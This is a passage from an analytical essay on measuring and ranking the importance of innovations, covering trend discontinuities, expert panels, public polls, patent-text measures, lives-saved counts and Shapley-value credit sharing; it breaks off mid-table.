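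Special relativity would probably have come soon without Einstein, but general relativity might have taken much longer. Einstein thought special relativity was ripe for discovery in 1905, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics. General relativity, which he completed ten years later, needed mathematics that few physicists knew. The two people who came closest to it, Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert, were arguably following his lead.

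Wars and political divisions have separated whole communities of scientists. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when citations to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent. The titles of papers from opposite sides also grew less alike every year until the war ended, which suggests that isolated groups drift towards different questions instead of finding the same answers independently. Soviet and American mathematicians worked partly apart for much longer. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet colleagues had done extensive work on a type of problem that had stumped him for twenty years.

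Clancy is unsure how much to conclude from this, because the Soviet collapse may not have greatly changed the quality of mathematics, and the most important ideas may have crossed the border or been discovered on both sides. Overall, he thinks the main body of knowledge is robust but its finer details are not. He worries that ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are exceptions, because few people were looking for them. Potter's sample includes some inventions of that kind and still has a high rate of rivals, but he calls this weak evidence.

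### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, has also measured innovations in years, but its method needs no information about rival inventors. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks for moments when a measure of technology suddenly jumped ahead of its trend, in order to judge whether AI is likely to make such a jump.

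The researchers collected data on 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building, and worked out how fast each had been rising before every new record. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new device reaches 800, that is a hundred years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. They called jumps of more than ten years moderate and jumps of more than a hundred years large. They then judged by eye whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to count as a real break, which they called a robust discontinuity. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

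| Event | What leapt ahead | Jump (years of earlier progress) |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
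| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| A ceramic superconductor (YBCO), 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |

These figures measure how far ahead of trend an innovation was, not d, although both are in years. The 1919 flight was 351 years ahead of the trend set by ships for crossing the Atlantic, meaning that ships would have taken that long to become as fast at their old rate of improvement. But the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the flight, and several other crews were preparing to try for it. If John Alcock and Arthur Brown had crashed, somebody else might well have flown the route soon afterwards.

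The size of a jump also depends on the choice of measure and on the assumed earlier trend. Nuclear weapons were far more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives, but did not clearly reduce the cost of a given amount of destruction. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had been accelerating towards a limit, which fits the figures for the Royal Navy's largest warships.

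The *Great Eastern* was also a commercial failure. It never filled its cargo holds, and its owners sold it after years of losses. Jumps were far more common in single features of a product, such as size, than in measures closer to what people wanted from it. The 16 trends in single features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22.

Many famous innovations hardly appear in the table. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead in how much cotton one person could clean in a day, but the data are poor, and two lesser-known earlier gins seem to have made much bigger leaps. Penicillin, which Science Heroes credits with saving 203 million lives, produced no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. Those deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely, and the drug it replaced was already fairly effective, though much more unpleasant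 to take. The study did not cover other infections, where penicillin may have mattered more. It also did not cover steam power, electricity or fertiliser, so their absence from the table is not evidence about how big a leap they made.

The 38 trends are not a fair sample, because the researchers picked ones they thought likely to contain a large and robust jump. At least one such jump appeared in 32 per cent of them. A comment on the LessWrong post *A prior for technological discontinuities* notes that this figure is the share of strong candidates that survived close checking, so it cannot show how common such jumps are in technology as a whole.

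Some jumps were predictable. A missile that coasts most of the way across an ocean has to travel extremely fast to get there. Anyone who had watched the range and speed of rockets rise in the 1950s could have forecast that the speed of a weapon across the Atlantic would jump as soon as a rocket could reach the other side. Similarly, aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing.

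Innovations that produce no clear jump can still change the speed of progress. After the printing press, the number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, although the immediate jump was not much bigger than the jumps in nearby centuries. Grace found sharp changes of speed in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one change coincided with a jump. She has not examined the link closely, but the overlap suggests that a jump often marks the start of a faster period.

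Neither AI trend in the study had a jump of even ten years. Chess programs' ratings rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a trend that covered just two years.

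## Expert lists, public polls and patent measures

Growth accounts, death counts and trend lines all need recorded quantities, and nobody recorded how much time alphabetical order saved people looking things up. The contraceptive pill, which Fallows credits with launching a social revolution, mostly changed lives in ways that GDP and death counts don't measure. Panels and polls can include such effects because each voter weighs whatever seems important, but voters rarely say what they weighed. Some economists have tried to do without voters by searching the text of patents for important inventions.

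### How The Atlantic made its list

*The Atlantic* asked each of its twelve panellists to choose and rank 25 innovations that came after the wheel. One panellist instead listed them by date, from cement to GPS satellites, and Padmasree Warrior of Cisco did not rank hers. Fallows writes that the magazine turned the answers into numbers and weighted the strength and breadth of the panel's support for each innovation "as reasonably as we could", but he does not give the formula.

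The choice of scoring formula could easily have changed the order. Suppose ten panellists ranked paper tenth and four ranked the telegraph first. If a first place earns 25 points, a second place 24 and so on, paper wins by 160 points to 100. If a first place earns one point, a second place half a point and a tenth place a tenth of a point, the telegraph wins by four points to one.

The panel agreed most about the printing press, which ten of the twelve panellists nominated and five ranked in their top three. Agreement fell quickly further down the list. Anaesthesia came 46th, and was included only because one panellist pushed hard for it.

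The economic historian Joel Mokyr was on the panel, and Northwestern magazine's *Essential Innovations* (2014) lists ten of his choices. The table shows which of the panel's top twelve are among them.

| Rank in The Atlantic | Innovation | Among Mokyr's ten? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Printing press | No |
| 2 | Electricity | No |
| 3 | Penicillin | No |
| 4 | Semiconductor electronics | No |
| 5 | Optical lenses | Yes |
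| 6 | Paper | Yes |
| 7 | Internal combustion engine | Yes, in one entry with steam |
| 8 | Vaccination | No |
| 9 | The internet | No |
| 10 | Steam engine | Yes |
| 11 | Nitrogen fixation | Yes |
| 12 | Sanitation systems | No |

Mokyr's ten choices leave out all of the panel's top four. They include steelmaking, alphabetical order, the telegraph, interchangeable parts, the germ theory of disease and the Jacquard loom, a French machine of 1804 that used punched cards to weave patterns. The last three are not among the magazine's fifty.

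Much of the disagreement is about how far back to trace the credit. Mokyr chose paper because printing books on parchment or clay tablets would have been very hard. He chose the loom because its punched cards were an early digital technology and influenced Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. The panel as a whole gave more credit to the later steps, the printing press and the semiconductor. (The ten may not be Mokyr's whole ballot, so he could have ranked the press lower down.)

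The same attribution problem occurs within the final list. Its note on electricity lists seven other entries that depend on electricity, including semiconductors, the telephone and television. The Green Revolution, ranked 22nd, combines nitrogen fixation, ranked 11th, with scientific plant breeding, ranked 38th, so the same harvests are credited to three entries.

### Polls with other voters

The US National Academy of Engineering (2000) ranked the twentieth century's greatest engineering achievements by their contribution to the quality of life. Twenty-nine engineering societies nominated up to ten achievements each. A committee of academy members met for two days in December 1999 and chose and ranked twenty achievements from a list of 105. The academy kept the committee members' names secret to avoid bias.

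| Innovation | Academy (20th century) | The Atlantic (since the wheel) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1 | 2 |
| Car | 2 | 18 |
| Aeroplane | 3 | 15 |
| Clean water or sanitation | 4 | 12 |
| Telephone | 9 | 24 |
| The internet | 13 | 9 |
| Antibiotics | 16, within "health technologies" | 3, as penicillin |

*The Atlantic* covered six thousand years, so most of its ranks are bound to be lower, but the order differs too. Its panel put penicillin 15 places above the car, while the academy put health technologies 14 places below the car. The academy gave fertiliser no entry of its own, although Smil had called ammonia synthesis the century's most important invention a year earlier.

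The academy was not a neutral judge. AIP's *Engineers Proclaim Top Achievements of 20th Century*, a physicists' account that complains that the list neglects physics, reports that the academy said openly that the project was partly meant to show the public how important and exciting engineering is. Engineers also disagreed among themselves. When the American Society of Mechanical Engineers surveyed its members in the same year, the 1,400 who replied put the Apollo moon programme first, according to Scientific American's *Mechanical Wonders of the Modern World* (2000), whereas the academy had put space exploration twelfth.

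The medical journal BMJ (2007) asked its readers for the most important medical advance since 1840, the year it began publishing. Readers sent in nominations, a panel of experts cut them to 15, and 11,341 people voted over ten days. Almost a third were doctors and a fifth were members of the public. Clean water and sewage disposal won with 15.8 per cent, followed by antibiotics with 15, anaesthesia with 14, vaccines with 12 and the structure of DNA with 9. The winning margin was only about 90 votes, so the order of the top two means little. Anaesthesia's third place is more informative, since it nearly missed *The Atlantic*'s list. Doctors may have ranked it higher because they know better than most people what surgery would be like without it.

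The sanitation vote also fits poorly with Mokyr's choice of germ theory. He argues that attempts to prevent disease before Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch were usually ineffective or misguided. But Edwin Chadwick, the lawyer whom the *BMJ* credits with pioneering piped water and sewers, believed that disease spread through foul air from bad drains. He was wrong about the cause, but the remedy he promoted worked. Someone who ranks innovations by their results can put sewers first, while someone who values understanding will prefer germ theory, which explained why sewers worked and led to much else.

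In 2005 listeners to *You and Yours*, a BBC radio programme, voted online for the most significant technology of the past two centuries. Milmo (2005) reports in *Two wheels good* that the bicycle took 59 per cent of 5,500 votes. The transistor and the electromagnetic induction ring, the device behind electricity generation, came next with 8 per cent each. The engineer Heinz Wolff argued for the bicycle on the grounds that it had brought affordable personal transport to people who could not pay for a coach.

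Cyclists had also organised to vote for the bicycle. The trade website BikeBiz's *Bicycle is best invention, Lord Broers is miffed* describes a news story on its own site, another on a second cycling site and an email from the cyclists' organisation CTC, all mobilising the vote. The bicycle received roughly 3,245 votes and its nearest rivals 440 each, so it would still have come first unless about 2,800 of its votes came from the campaign. A national campaign could probably produce that many, so the result is weak evidence of what listeners in general thought. Half of the voters chose the internet as the technology they would take to a desert island, though it had won only 4 per cent of the main vote.

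Gallup's polls avoid this problem because its interviewers telephone a sample of the whole adult population. Gallup has also asked Americans the same question twice, which shows how opinion changes. *Electricity Retains Power as Greatest Invention* (Winseman, 2005) compares the answers.

| Greatest invention ever | 1947 (%) | 2005 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, electric light or appliances | 29 | 21 |
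| Atomic bomb | 17 | under 0.5 |
| Radio | 12 | under 0.5 |
| Car | 4 | 13 |
| Computer | not listed | 11 |

In 1947 the public had known about the atomic bomb for less than two years, and radio was the main entertainment at home. By 2005 hardly anyone named either. Both still mattered historically, so much of their earlier support must have come from being new or in daily use. But the car was already old in 1947 and gained support anyway. Only 2 per cent of people in 2005 named medical advances, which would dominate a ranking by lives saved. "Greatest" also doesn't have to mean "best", since in 1947 the bomb also topped the list of inventions that people wished nobody had made.

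### Recent and Western inventions

The lists lean towards recent inventions, though it is hard to say how much of this is bias. Of *The Atlantic*'s fifty entries, 28 date from 1840 or later, a period covering about 3 per cent of the six thousand years the panel considered. Innovation sped up in that period, so an unbiased list would also lean towards it. Fallows suspects that a panel a century earlier would have included coal and the machine gun and put railways and the bicycle near the top. None of these is on the 2013 list. If he is right, how a panel ranks the same inventions depends partly on when it is asked.

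Every entry that *The Atlantic* dates after the twelfth century came from Europe or North America. This is partly accurate, because industrialisation began there. But the list dates the printing press to Johannes Gutenberg's work in the 1430s, although printers in China and Korea had used movable type long before. All twelve panellists worked in the United States or Canada, and a panel in Beijing might have dated printing differently.

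National polls deliberately consider only one country's innovations. In 2013, more than 50,000 people voted for the greatest British innovation of the previous hundred years. The Royal Society's *Turing’s Universal Machine Voted Greatest British Innovation of 20th Century* (2013) announced the winner, a theoretical machine that the mathematician Alan Turing imagined in the 1930s. It laid the foundations of computing, but it was an idea rather than something people had put to use, so it was not an innovation on the usual definition. It also had a famous inventor, and the celebrity Stephen Fry argued for it.

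*The Atlantic*'s panel was much less inclined to choose innovations associated with individual inventors. Fallows was struck by how few of the fifty breakthroughs he could tie to a single inventor, and pasteurisation is the only modern breakthrough on the list named after its discoverer.

### Lists that test a theory

Economists have also drawn up lists to test theories of growth. In the 1970s the German economist Gerhard Mensch collected "basic innovations", which start new industries, and argued that they cluster in depressions, especially in the 1880s and 1930s. Such clustering would help explain long waves, the cycles of roughly fifty years that some economists see in the history of growth. Christopher Freeman and his colleagues at the University of Sussex objected to Mensch's choice of innovations and to his dates for them. Other economists compiled rival lists and disagreed about whether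 the clusters were real.

Their disagreement is not surprising, because such a list has only a few dozen entries per century, and moving a handful of dates can create or remove a cluster. Penicillin belongs to 1928 if dated by its discovery and to the 1940s if dated by wide use. Neither date falls in the depression of the 1930s, but a list that used the first successful work on purifying the drug would put it near the end of that decade.

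Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed general purpose technologies, which are widely used, can be improved and spur other innovations. Their list of about two dozen runs from the domestication of plants, through writing, the waterwheel and the three-masted sailing ship, to electricity and the computer. Others use a much shorter list. Kishtainy names steam, electricity and information technology, and thinks AI will probably be next. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence’s New Clothes?*, found that researchers had also applied the term to carbon nanotubes, 3D printing and a technique for recombining DNA.

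The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that "general purpose technology" is a very useful category. He points out that a single-purpose invention, such as the cotton gin, can have a large effect on productivity, and that one with many purposes, such as the felt-tipped pen, can have a small effect. Lipsey and his colleagues reply that they never said only general purpose technologies matter, and that the pen fails one of their tests because it has many close substitutes.

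Their reply excludes the pen from the category by testing for close substitutes, but applying that test requires a judgement about what would have happened without the technology. Railways are on their list, but whether they pass depends on whose estimate of how well boats could have replaced them one accepts, Fogel's or Hornbeck and Rotemberg's.

The history of electricity gives some support to Field's main point, that calling something a general purpose technology does not show how much it mattered. Petralia (2018) used American patents to test whether electricity had the features of a general purpose technology, and concluded that it did. But Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, found no general boost to productivity as electric power spread in the early twentieth century. The gains varied widely between countries and industries.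 Lipsey and his colleagues would not see this as a contradiction, because they define these technologies by their features rather than their effects on growth.

The category is more informative about how long an effect might last. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast general purpose technologies with inventions like the light bulb, which raises productivity growth only while people are adopting it. After that, output per hour stays higher but no longer grows faster. A panel that votes for "electricity" is ranking the light bulb together with the dynamo, whose effect on growth lasted much longer.

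Vannuccini and Prytkova argued in 2021 that it was premature to call AI a general-purpose technology. They thought AI was more like a large technical system, such as a telecommunications network, because it needs computing power, data and institutions as well as algorithms. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as part of the innovation, which is hard to settle for electricity too.

### Finding breakthroughs in patent text

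The usual way to measure a patent's importance is to count how many later patents cite it. American patents did not cite earlier ones consistently until 1947, so the count works badly for older inventions. Bell's 1876 telephone patent had received ten citations by 2018, the first in 1956. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) instead compared the text of more than nine million American patents, and counted a patent as important if its wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

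They first give each word *w* in patent *p* a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{uses of } w \text{ in } p}{\text{all words in } p} \times \log\left(\frac{\text{patents before } p}{1 + \text{earlier patents that use } w}\right)$$

A word gets a high weight if the patent uses it often and earlier patents rarely did. The calculation must leave out later patents. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which tens of thousands of patents used over the next century. A standard formula would count all of those and give the phrase a low weight, making one of the most original patents of its time look ordinary.

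The weights give a similarity score, ρ, for any two patents. It is 0 if they share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Half of all pairs score below 0.08. The importance of patent *j* is then:

$$q_j = \frac{\text{sum of } \rho \text{ with patents filed in the next 10 years}}{\text{sum of } \rho \text{ with patents filed in the previous 5 years}}$$

Elias Howe's 1846 sewing machine patent illustrates the idea. No patent from the previous five years closely resembled it, but sixteen from the next five years did, all for improvements to sewing machines. A randomly chosen patent for a petroleum lamp cover closely resembled seven patents from before it and five from after.

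Finally, Kelly and colleagues subtract the average score for each patent's issue year and call the top 10 per cent of patents breakthroughs.

The table shows how some well-known patents rank on this measure and on citations, taken from the *Online Appendix* by Kelly and colleagues. A score of 99 means the patent ranks above 99 per cent of all patents. The citation scores include all citations since the patent, with the same adjustment for year.

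| Patent | Rank by text | Rank by citations |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone, 1876 | 100 | 95 |
| Aeroplane, 1906 | 100 | 99 |
| One-click buying, 1999 | 100 | 100 |
| Milton Bradley's board game, 1866 | 100 | 81 |
| Haber's ammonia process, 1910 | 99 | 54 |
| Transistor, 1950 | 90 | 100 |
| Xerography (photocopying), 1942 | 58 | 100 |
| Jet engine, 1946 | 31 | 97 |
| Pasteurisation, 1873 | 26 | 38 |
| Dynamite, 1868 | 9 | 92 |
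| Morse code, 1840 | 3 | 81 |

Haber's patent is the strongest example in the method's favor. Later patents cited it only once, but it introduced vocabulary that other inventors soon adopted. The failures at the bottom of the ranking are just as striking. One cause is the ten-year window, which misses patents whose influence came later. Later patents cited the xerography patent 738 times, but the first really successful office copier did not go on sale until 1959.

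Some of the top rankings are doubtful too. A patent scores highly when many later patents repeat its new words, which can happen because the idea was important or because people in the field had begun to patent far more. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing the surge in software patents. That surge may partly explain why Amazon's one-click buying scores as highly as the aeroplane.

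### Testing the patent measure

Kelly and colleagues collected about 250 historically important patents from online lists, including one from the patent office itself. These patents had an average rank of 78 on their measure, compared with the 50 expected by chance. Citations did almost as well, at 75, but they had decades or even centuries to accumulate. SIEPR's *Which revolution is more historic*, which describes an earlier version of the work, reports a similar test on a much-cited list of 110 American patents, 40 per cent of which ranked in the top tenth. That is four times the share expected by chance, but most of the list still fell outside the top tenth. Agreement with lists of famous patents shows only that the measure finds famous patents, so reproducing any bias in the lists would improve its score.

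Productivity is a more independent test. In the decades after 1948, a rise of one standard deviation in the number of breakthroughs per person was associated, after some delay, with TFP growth about half a percentage point a year faster. Across 86 manufacturing industries since 1987, the same rise in an industry's breakthroughs was associated with growth about one point a year faster over the next five years. It had no significant link with growth in the years before, which makes it less likely that the association arose because fast-growing industries filed more patents. An index built from citations had no significant link with productivity growth.

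This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real about whole industries and periods. It is much weaker evidence about any single patent, because errors like those on Morse code and one-click buying can cancel out across thousands of patents.

The measure also depends on how one adjusts for time. In the earlier version that SIEPR describes, the biggest surge of important inventions came in the early to mid-1800s. The 2020 version has three waves, in 1870–80, 1920–35 and from 1985 onwards. Without the yearly adjustment, nearly all the well-known patents of the 1840s and 1850s score above 95, including a toothbrush at 98. The number of patents was growing fast, so each had few earlier patents to resemble and many later ones that could resemble it. Subtracting the yearly average lowers the toothbrush's score to 61. But if the typical patent of the 1850s really was more important than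 the typical patent of the 1950s, the adjustment would hide that difference.

Patent measures miss many of the innovations that panels and voters rank highly. The data begin in 1840, after 22 of *The Atlantic*'s fifty breakthroughs had appeared, including five of its top dozen, and cover only inventions patented in the United States. Nobody could patent the germ theory of disease or alphabetical order, and a city's decision to build sewers appears only through the patents on pipes and pumps. A patent also requires a named inventor and a definite claim, so the method favours distinct devices over gradual improvements by many people, as in farming.

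## Where the measures diverge, and why

The table compares eight innovations on the five kinds of measure. The growth figures, mostly from Crafts, give the percentage points a year that a technology added to labour productivity in its best period. Social savings are percentages of national output, and the counts of lives come from Science Heroes. The timing column lists rivals because nobody has a good estimate of the delay in years for any of the eight. The last column gives the rank that *The Atlantic*'s panel chose. An empty cell means no usable estimate exists.

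| Innovation | Growth (points a year) | Social saving (% of output) | Lives saved (millions) | Rival inventors | Panel rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 0.38, including railways | 1.8 | | | 10 |
| Railways | 0.26 | 2.7 to 27 | | | Outside top 50 |
| Electricity | 0.14 to 0.98 | | | | 2 |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | | | 2,300 | One serious attempt | 11 |
| Penicillin | | | 203 | | 3 |
| Vaccination | | | About 400 | | 8 |
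| Semiconductors | 1.79, for all information technology | | | Idea patented over 20 years earlier | 4 |
| Printing | | | | Movable type in East Asia | 1 |

Half of the forty cells are empty. Only the panel's column is complete, because a panel can rank anything. Four technologies have a growth figure, three have a count of lives, and none has both. Researchers tend to measure an innovation by whatever made it famous, so the measures seldom cover the same innovation. An empty cell means that a figure is missing, not that the effect was zero. Electricity has no count of lives, but it must have saved a great many people by running water pumps, refrigerators and operating theatres. The printing press, which the panel put first, has no figure on any of the three measures that produce amounts.

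Where the columns do overlap, they often disagree. Fertiliser, vaccination and penicillin have both a count of lives and a panel rank, and the two orders are exact opposites. (With only three items that would happen by chance one time in six, so it is not evidence that panels dislike saving lives.)

Two figures in the same column may not be comparable. Crafts calculated steam's social saving by comparing the engines of 1910 with those of 1870, whereas Fogel compared railways with boats and wagons. Crafts's 1.8 per cent is therefore the gain from forty years of improvements to steam engines, and it leaves out whatever Britain gained from using steam instead of water wheels in 1870.

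### Why innovations change places

Rankings differ because people value different things. A count of lives saved puts fertiliser far above the printing press, to which few saved lives can be attributed. The panel put the press first and fertiliser eleventh, presumably because its members gave a lot of weight to knowledge. One of them, the historian Leslie Berlin, declined to make a single list and grouped her nominations by purpose. Fallows adapted her scheme, with separate groups for innovations that extend life, expand the intellect, raise output or kill. He conceded that nobody could fairly compare the atomic bomb with the plough, but the magazine's list ranks nuclear fission 21st and the mouldboard plough 30th. Whether a reader accepts that order may depend on whether they care more about power between states or about food.

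Rankings also depend on whether they take account of what people would have used instead. The panel ranked the personal computer 16th and anaesthesia 46th. When Fallows asked which he would miss more, he moved anaesthesia into the top ten, above the computer. He had got along well enough before personal computers, but he still remembered having dental work in England without an anaesthetic. Growth accounting, unlike his test, leaves out the alternatives, and it would favour the computer because people spend much more on computers than on anaesthetics.

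The ranking can change with the period even when the method and the country stay the same. In Britain, railways added about twice as much to productivity growth as stationary steam engines did in 1850–70, but only half as much in 1870–1910. Companies had built railways in a rush, and by 1855 their capital was worth 30 per cent of a year's GDP. After 1870 they had much less left to build, while factories kept buying engines.

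An innovation's effect also depends on where it is used. Crafts cites research finding that British railways did little to change where firms located, because canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow. Much American farmland had no waterway nearby, so a railway made more difference there.

Poll organisers decide which period's inventions are eligible. Scientific American's *What Are the 10 Greatest Inventions of Our Time?* describes a competition the magazine ran in 1913, open only to patentable inventions that had reached the market since 1888, so steam, railways and printing could not have won. The article adds that people notice an invention most while they can see the changes it causes, which is why electricity impresses us less than it once did.

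Whether penicillin or vaccination ranks higher depends on where one innovation ends and the next begins. Science Heroes credits penicillin with saving 203 million lives, more than measles vaccine (130 million) or the eradication of smallpox (122 million). All the vaccines together total about 400 million, so vaccination ranks above penicillin if it counts as a single innovation. The starting date also matters. The 122 million appears to cover only the campaign that finally eradicated smallpox, and on that count smallpox vaccination ranks below penicillin. Why Evolution Is True's *Which scientists saved the most lives* (2017) credits Edward Jenner, who popularised smallpox vaccination in the 1790s, with 530 million, which puts it above penicillin.

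The last reason is that credit for the same lives can be divided in different ways. Science Heroes credits statins with saving 26 million lives and vitamin A for children with 23 million. But it credits the same 26 million to the discovery that cholesterol is linked to heart attacks, without which doctors would have had little reason to prescribe a drug that lowers cholesterol. If the two contributions share the credit equally, statins fall to 13 million and rank below vitamin A.

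### Sharing the credit for blood transfusion

The top four rows of the Science Heroes list count the same lives twice. The list credits 2.3 billion lives each to the method for making fertiliser and the engineering behind it, and 1.1 billion each to blood groups and blood storage. These four rows add up to 6.8 billion, more than the site's own total of 5.1 billion for all 56 discoveries.

The site's total of 5,102,300,000 is exactly the sum of the whole list if each group of survivors is counted only once. This means counting one entry for fertiliser, one for transfusion, and one for each other set of overlapping contributions, such as the tuberculosis drug and the protocol for giving it. Whoever calculated the total avoided double counting, but every contributor still gets full credit in the rows.

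Giving each contributor full credit is reasonable when the question is how many people would have died without that contribution. BBC Science Focus' *The 5 people who saved the most human lives in history* explains that early transfusions often killed the patient, and that Karl Landsteiner worked out why in 1901 by discovering blood groups. Transfusion became practical only in 1914, when Albert Hustin found a way to stop blood clotting in storage and transport. If transfusion needed both advances, removing either one would lose all 1.1 billion lives, so the full figure is correct for each. It is a mistake, however, to treat the two figures as shares and add them.

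Vaccine researchers have the same problem. The Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium, which estimates the deaths that vaccines prevent in poorer countries, gives the example of a child who needs two vaccines to survive. The child would die of Hib meningitis at three months without the first and of measles at fifteen months without the second. A separate team models each disease and assumes the other vaccines are given, so both teams count the child as saved.

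The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides credit into shares that do add up. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time. Each gets credit for the lives that its arrival adds, and the final share is the average over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\Big[v(\text{earlier arrivals and } i) - v(\text{earlier arrivals})\Big]$$

Here φ is the credit due to contributor *i*, n is the number of contributors, n! is the number of orders in which they could arrive, and v is the number of lives that a given set of contributions would save. If blood typing and storage are useless without each other, the calculation is short.

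| Order of arrival | Lives added by typing | Lives added by storage |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, then storage | 0 | 1.1 billion |
| Storage, then typing | 1.1 billion | 0 |
| Average | 0.55 billion | 0.55 billion |

The same reasoning gives the fertiliser method and its engineering 1.15 billion each, and the four rows now add up to 3.4 billion.

The shares need not be equal. Typing had some use without storage, because a doctor could pass blood straight from a matched donor to the patient. Storage might have had some use without typing, because an unmatched transfusion sometimes works by luck. Suppose typing alone would have saved 200 million people and storage alone 100 million. Typing adds 200 million when it comes first and 1,000 million when it comes second, so its share is the average, 600 million. Storage gets the other 500 million.

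Those two suppositions make the method hard to apply. It requires an estimate of the lives saved by every possible combination of contributions, including combinations that never occurred. Two contributions have four possible combinations, counting the one with neither. Ten have 1,024, and the 56 discoveries on the list have about 72 quadrillion.

It also requires a decision about who counts as a contributor. BBC Science Focus names Hustin for storage, while BBVA OpenMind's *The Lifesavers of Science* credits transfusion to Landsteiner and Richard Lewisohn. Suppose Hustin and Lewisohn each found a way to keep blood from clotting, and transfusion needed only one of the two. Landsteiner's share is then 733 million, and the other two get 183 million each. If transfusion needed both men's work, all three get 367 million, which halves Landsteiner's share although his own work is the same.

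More oddly, the averaging gives every order of arrival the same weight, even orders that could not have happened. For example, few chemists would have looked for statins before anyone had linked cholesterol to heart attacks.

Epidemiologists use the same averaging to divide responsibility for a disease among its causes. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) applied it to ten risk factors for stroke, using data on patients and healthy people from 32 countries. The method simulates removing the risk factors one after another in a random order, records how much each removal reduces strokes, and repeats this for at least a thousand orders. Removing one factor also changes others, since a better diet lowers blood pressure, so the method requires assumptions about which factors cause which, and that no important common cause is missing. Even so,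 the data included people who smoked and had normal blood pressure, and people with high blood pressure who never smoked. Rankings of innovations lack comparable data, because nobody can observe a twentieth century that had stored blood but no blood groups.

The Shapley value also divides credit among contributors instead of measuring the difference each one made. If either Hustin's or Lewisohn's work would have been enough, transfusion would have saved just as many lives without Hustin, yet he is still credited with 183 million. That seems fair for deciding whom to thank, but a funder who wants to know whether paying for Hustin's research made any difference should use zero.

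### Disagreements that better data could settle

A useful test for any disagreement is whether two people with perfect records would still have it. Perfect records would settle some disagreements, such as any that rest on the figure of 6,578 infant deaths in Pittsburgh in 1901, which actually counts deaths at all ages.

Lists of lives saved probably contain many errors of this kind. The Wellcome Collection's catalogue gives the chapter titles of a 2008 book about lifesaving scientists, with a figure for each. These figures are useful to compare with the current Science Heroes list.

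| Discovery | 2008 book (million lives) | Science Heroes, 2025 (million lives) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat of the Green Revolution | 245 | 245 |
| Smallpox eradication | 122 | 122 |
| Penicillin | 80 | 203 |
| DDT against malaria | 21 | 37 |
| Insulin | 16 | 200 |

Seventeen more years of use cannot explain a twelvefold rise for insulin, which doctors had already been using for more than eighty years in 2008. Insulin ranked below DDT in the book and now ranks far above it. The wheat figure should have risen since 2008, because people have gone on eating the wheat, but it is the same. *Why Evolution Is True* gave 259 million in 2017, so the figure seems to have risen and then fallen back. A published method, with the number of patients and their risk of dying, would remove most of these differences or at least show where they come from.

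Price indices are a similar but harder case. Adjusting the prices of electric motors for quality, as American statisticians did for computers, would make it easier to compare how much electricity and information technology contributed to growth. Economists would still have to decide how much better one machine is than another, but they have sales records to help.

Better data would not always change a ranking. Costs from textile districts imply that the TFP of steam power fell by 0.6 per cent a year in 1800–30. Crafts found this hard to believe for the country as a whole, so he assumed no growth. He thought the true figure lay between a fall of 0.6 per cent and a rise of 1.2 per cent. Steam engines then accounted for such a small share of national income that no figure in this range would alter his conclusions.

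Other disagreements are about what would have happened if history had gone differently. Examples are how cheap canal transport in America would have become if railways had never drawn away its traffic, and how long the world would have waited for synthetic ammonia if Haber had worked on another problem. These questions presumably have answers, and evidence about rivals and costs can rule out some possible answers, but even a complete historical record would not contain the right ones.

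The remaining disagreements don't depend on evidence. Even if historians agreed on exactly who would have starved without fertiliser and who would never have been born, they could still disagree about whether fertiliser ranks above penicillin. Two economists with identical figures can rank railways and steam engines differently, without either being mistaken, because one cares about their effects in 1860 and the other about their effects in 1900.

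### Would a combined index help?

An obvious response is to merge the measures into one index, most simply by counting each measure's ranking as one vote. For example, we could rank penicillin, semiconductors and fertiliser by a panel's judgement, by lives saved and by contribution to growth.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Atlantic*'s panel | Penicillin | Semiconductors | Fertiliser |
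| Lives saved | Fertiliser | Penicillin | Semiconductors |
| Contribution to growth | Semiconductors | Fertiliser | Penicillin |

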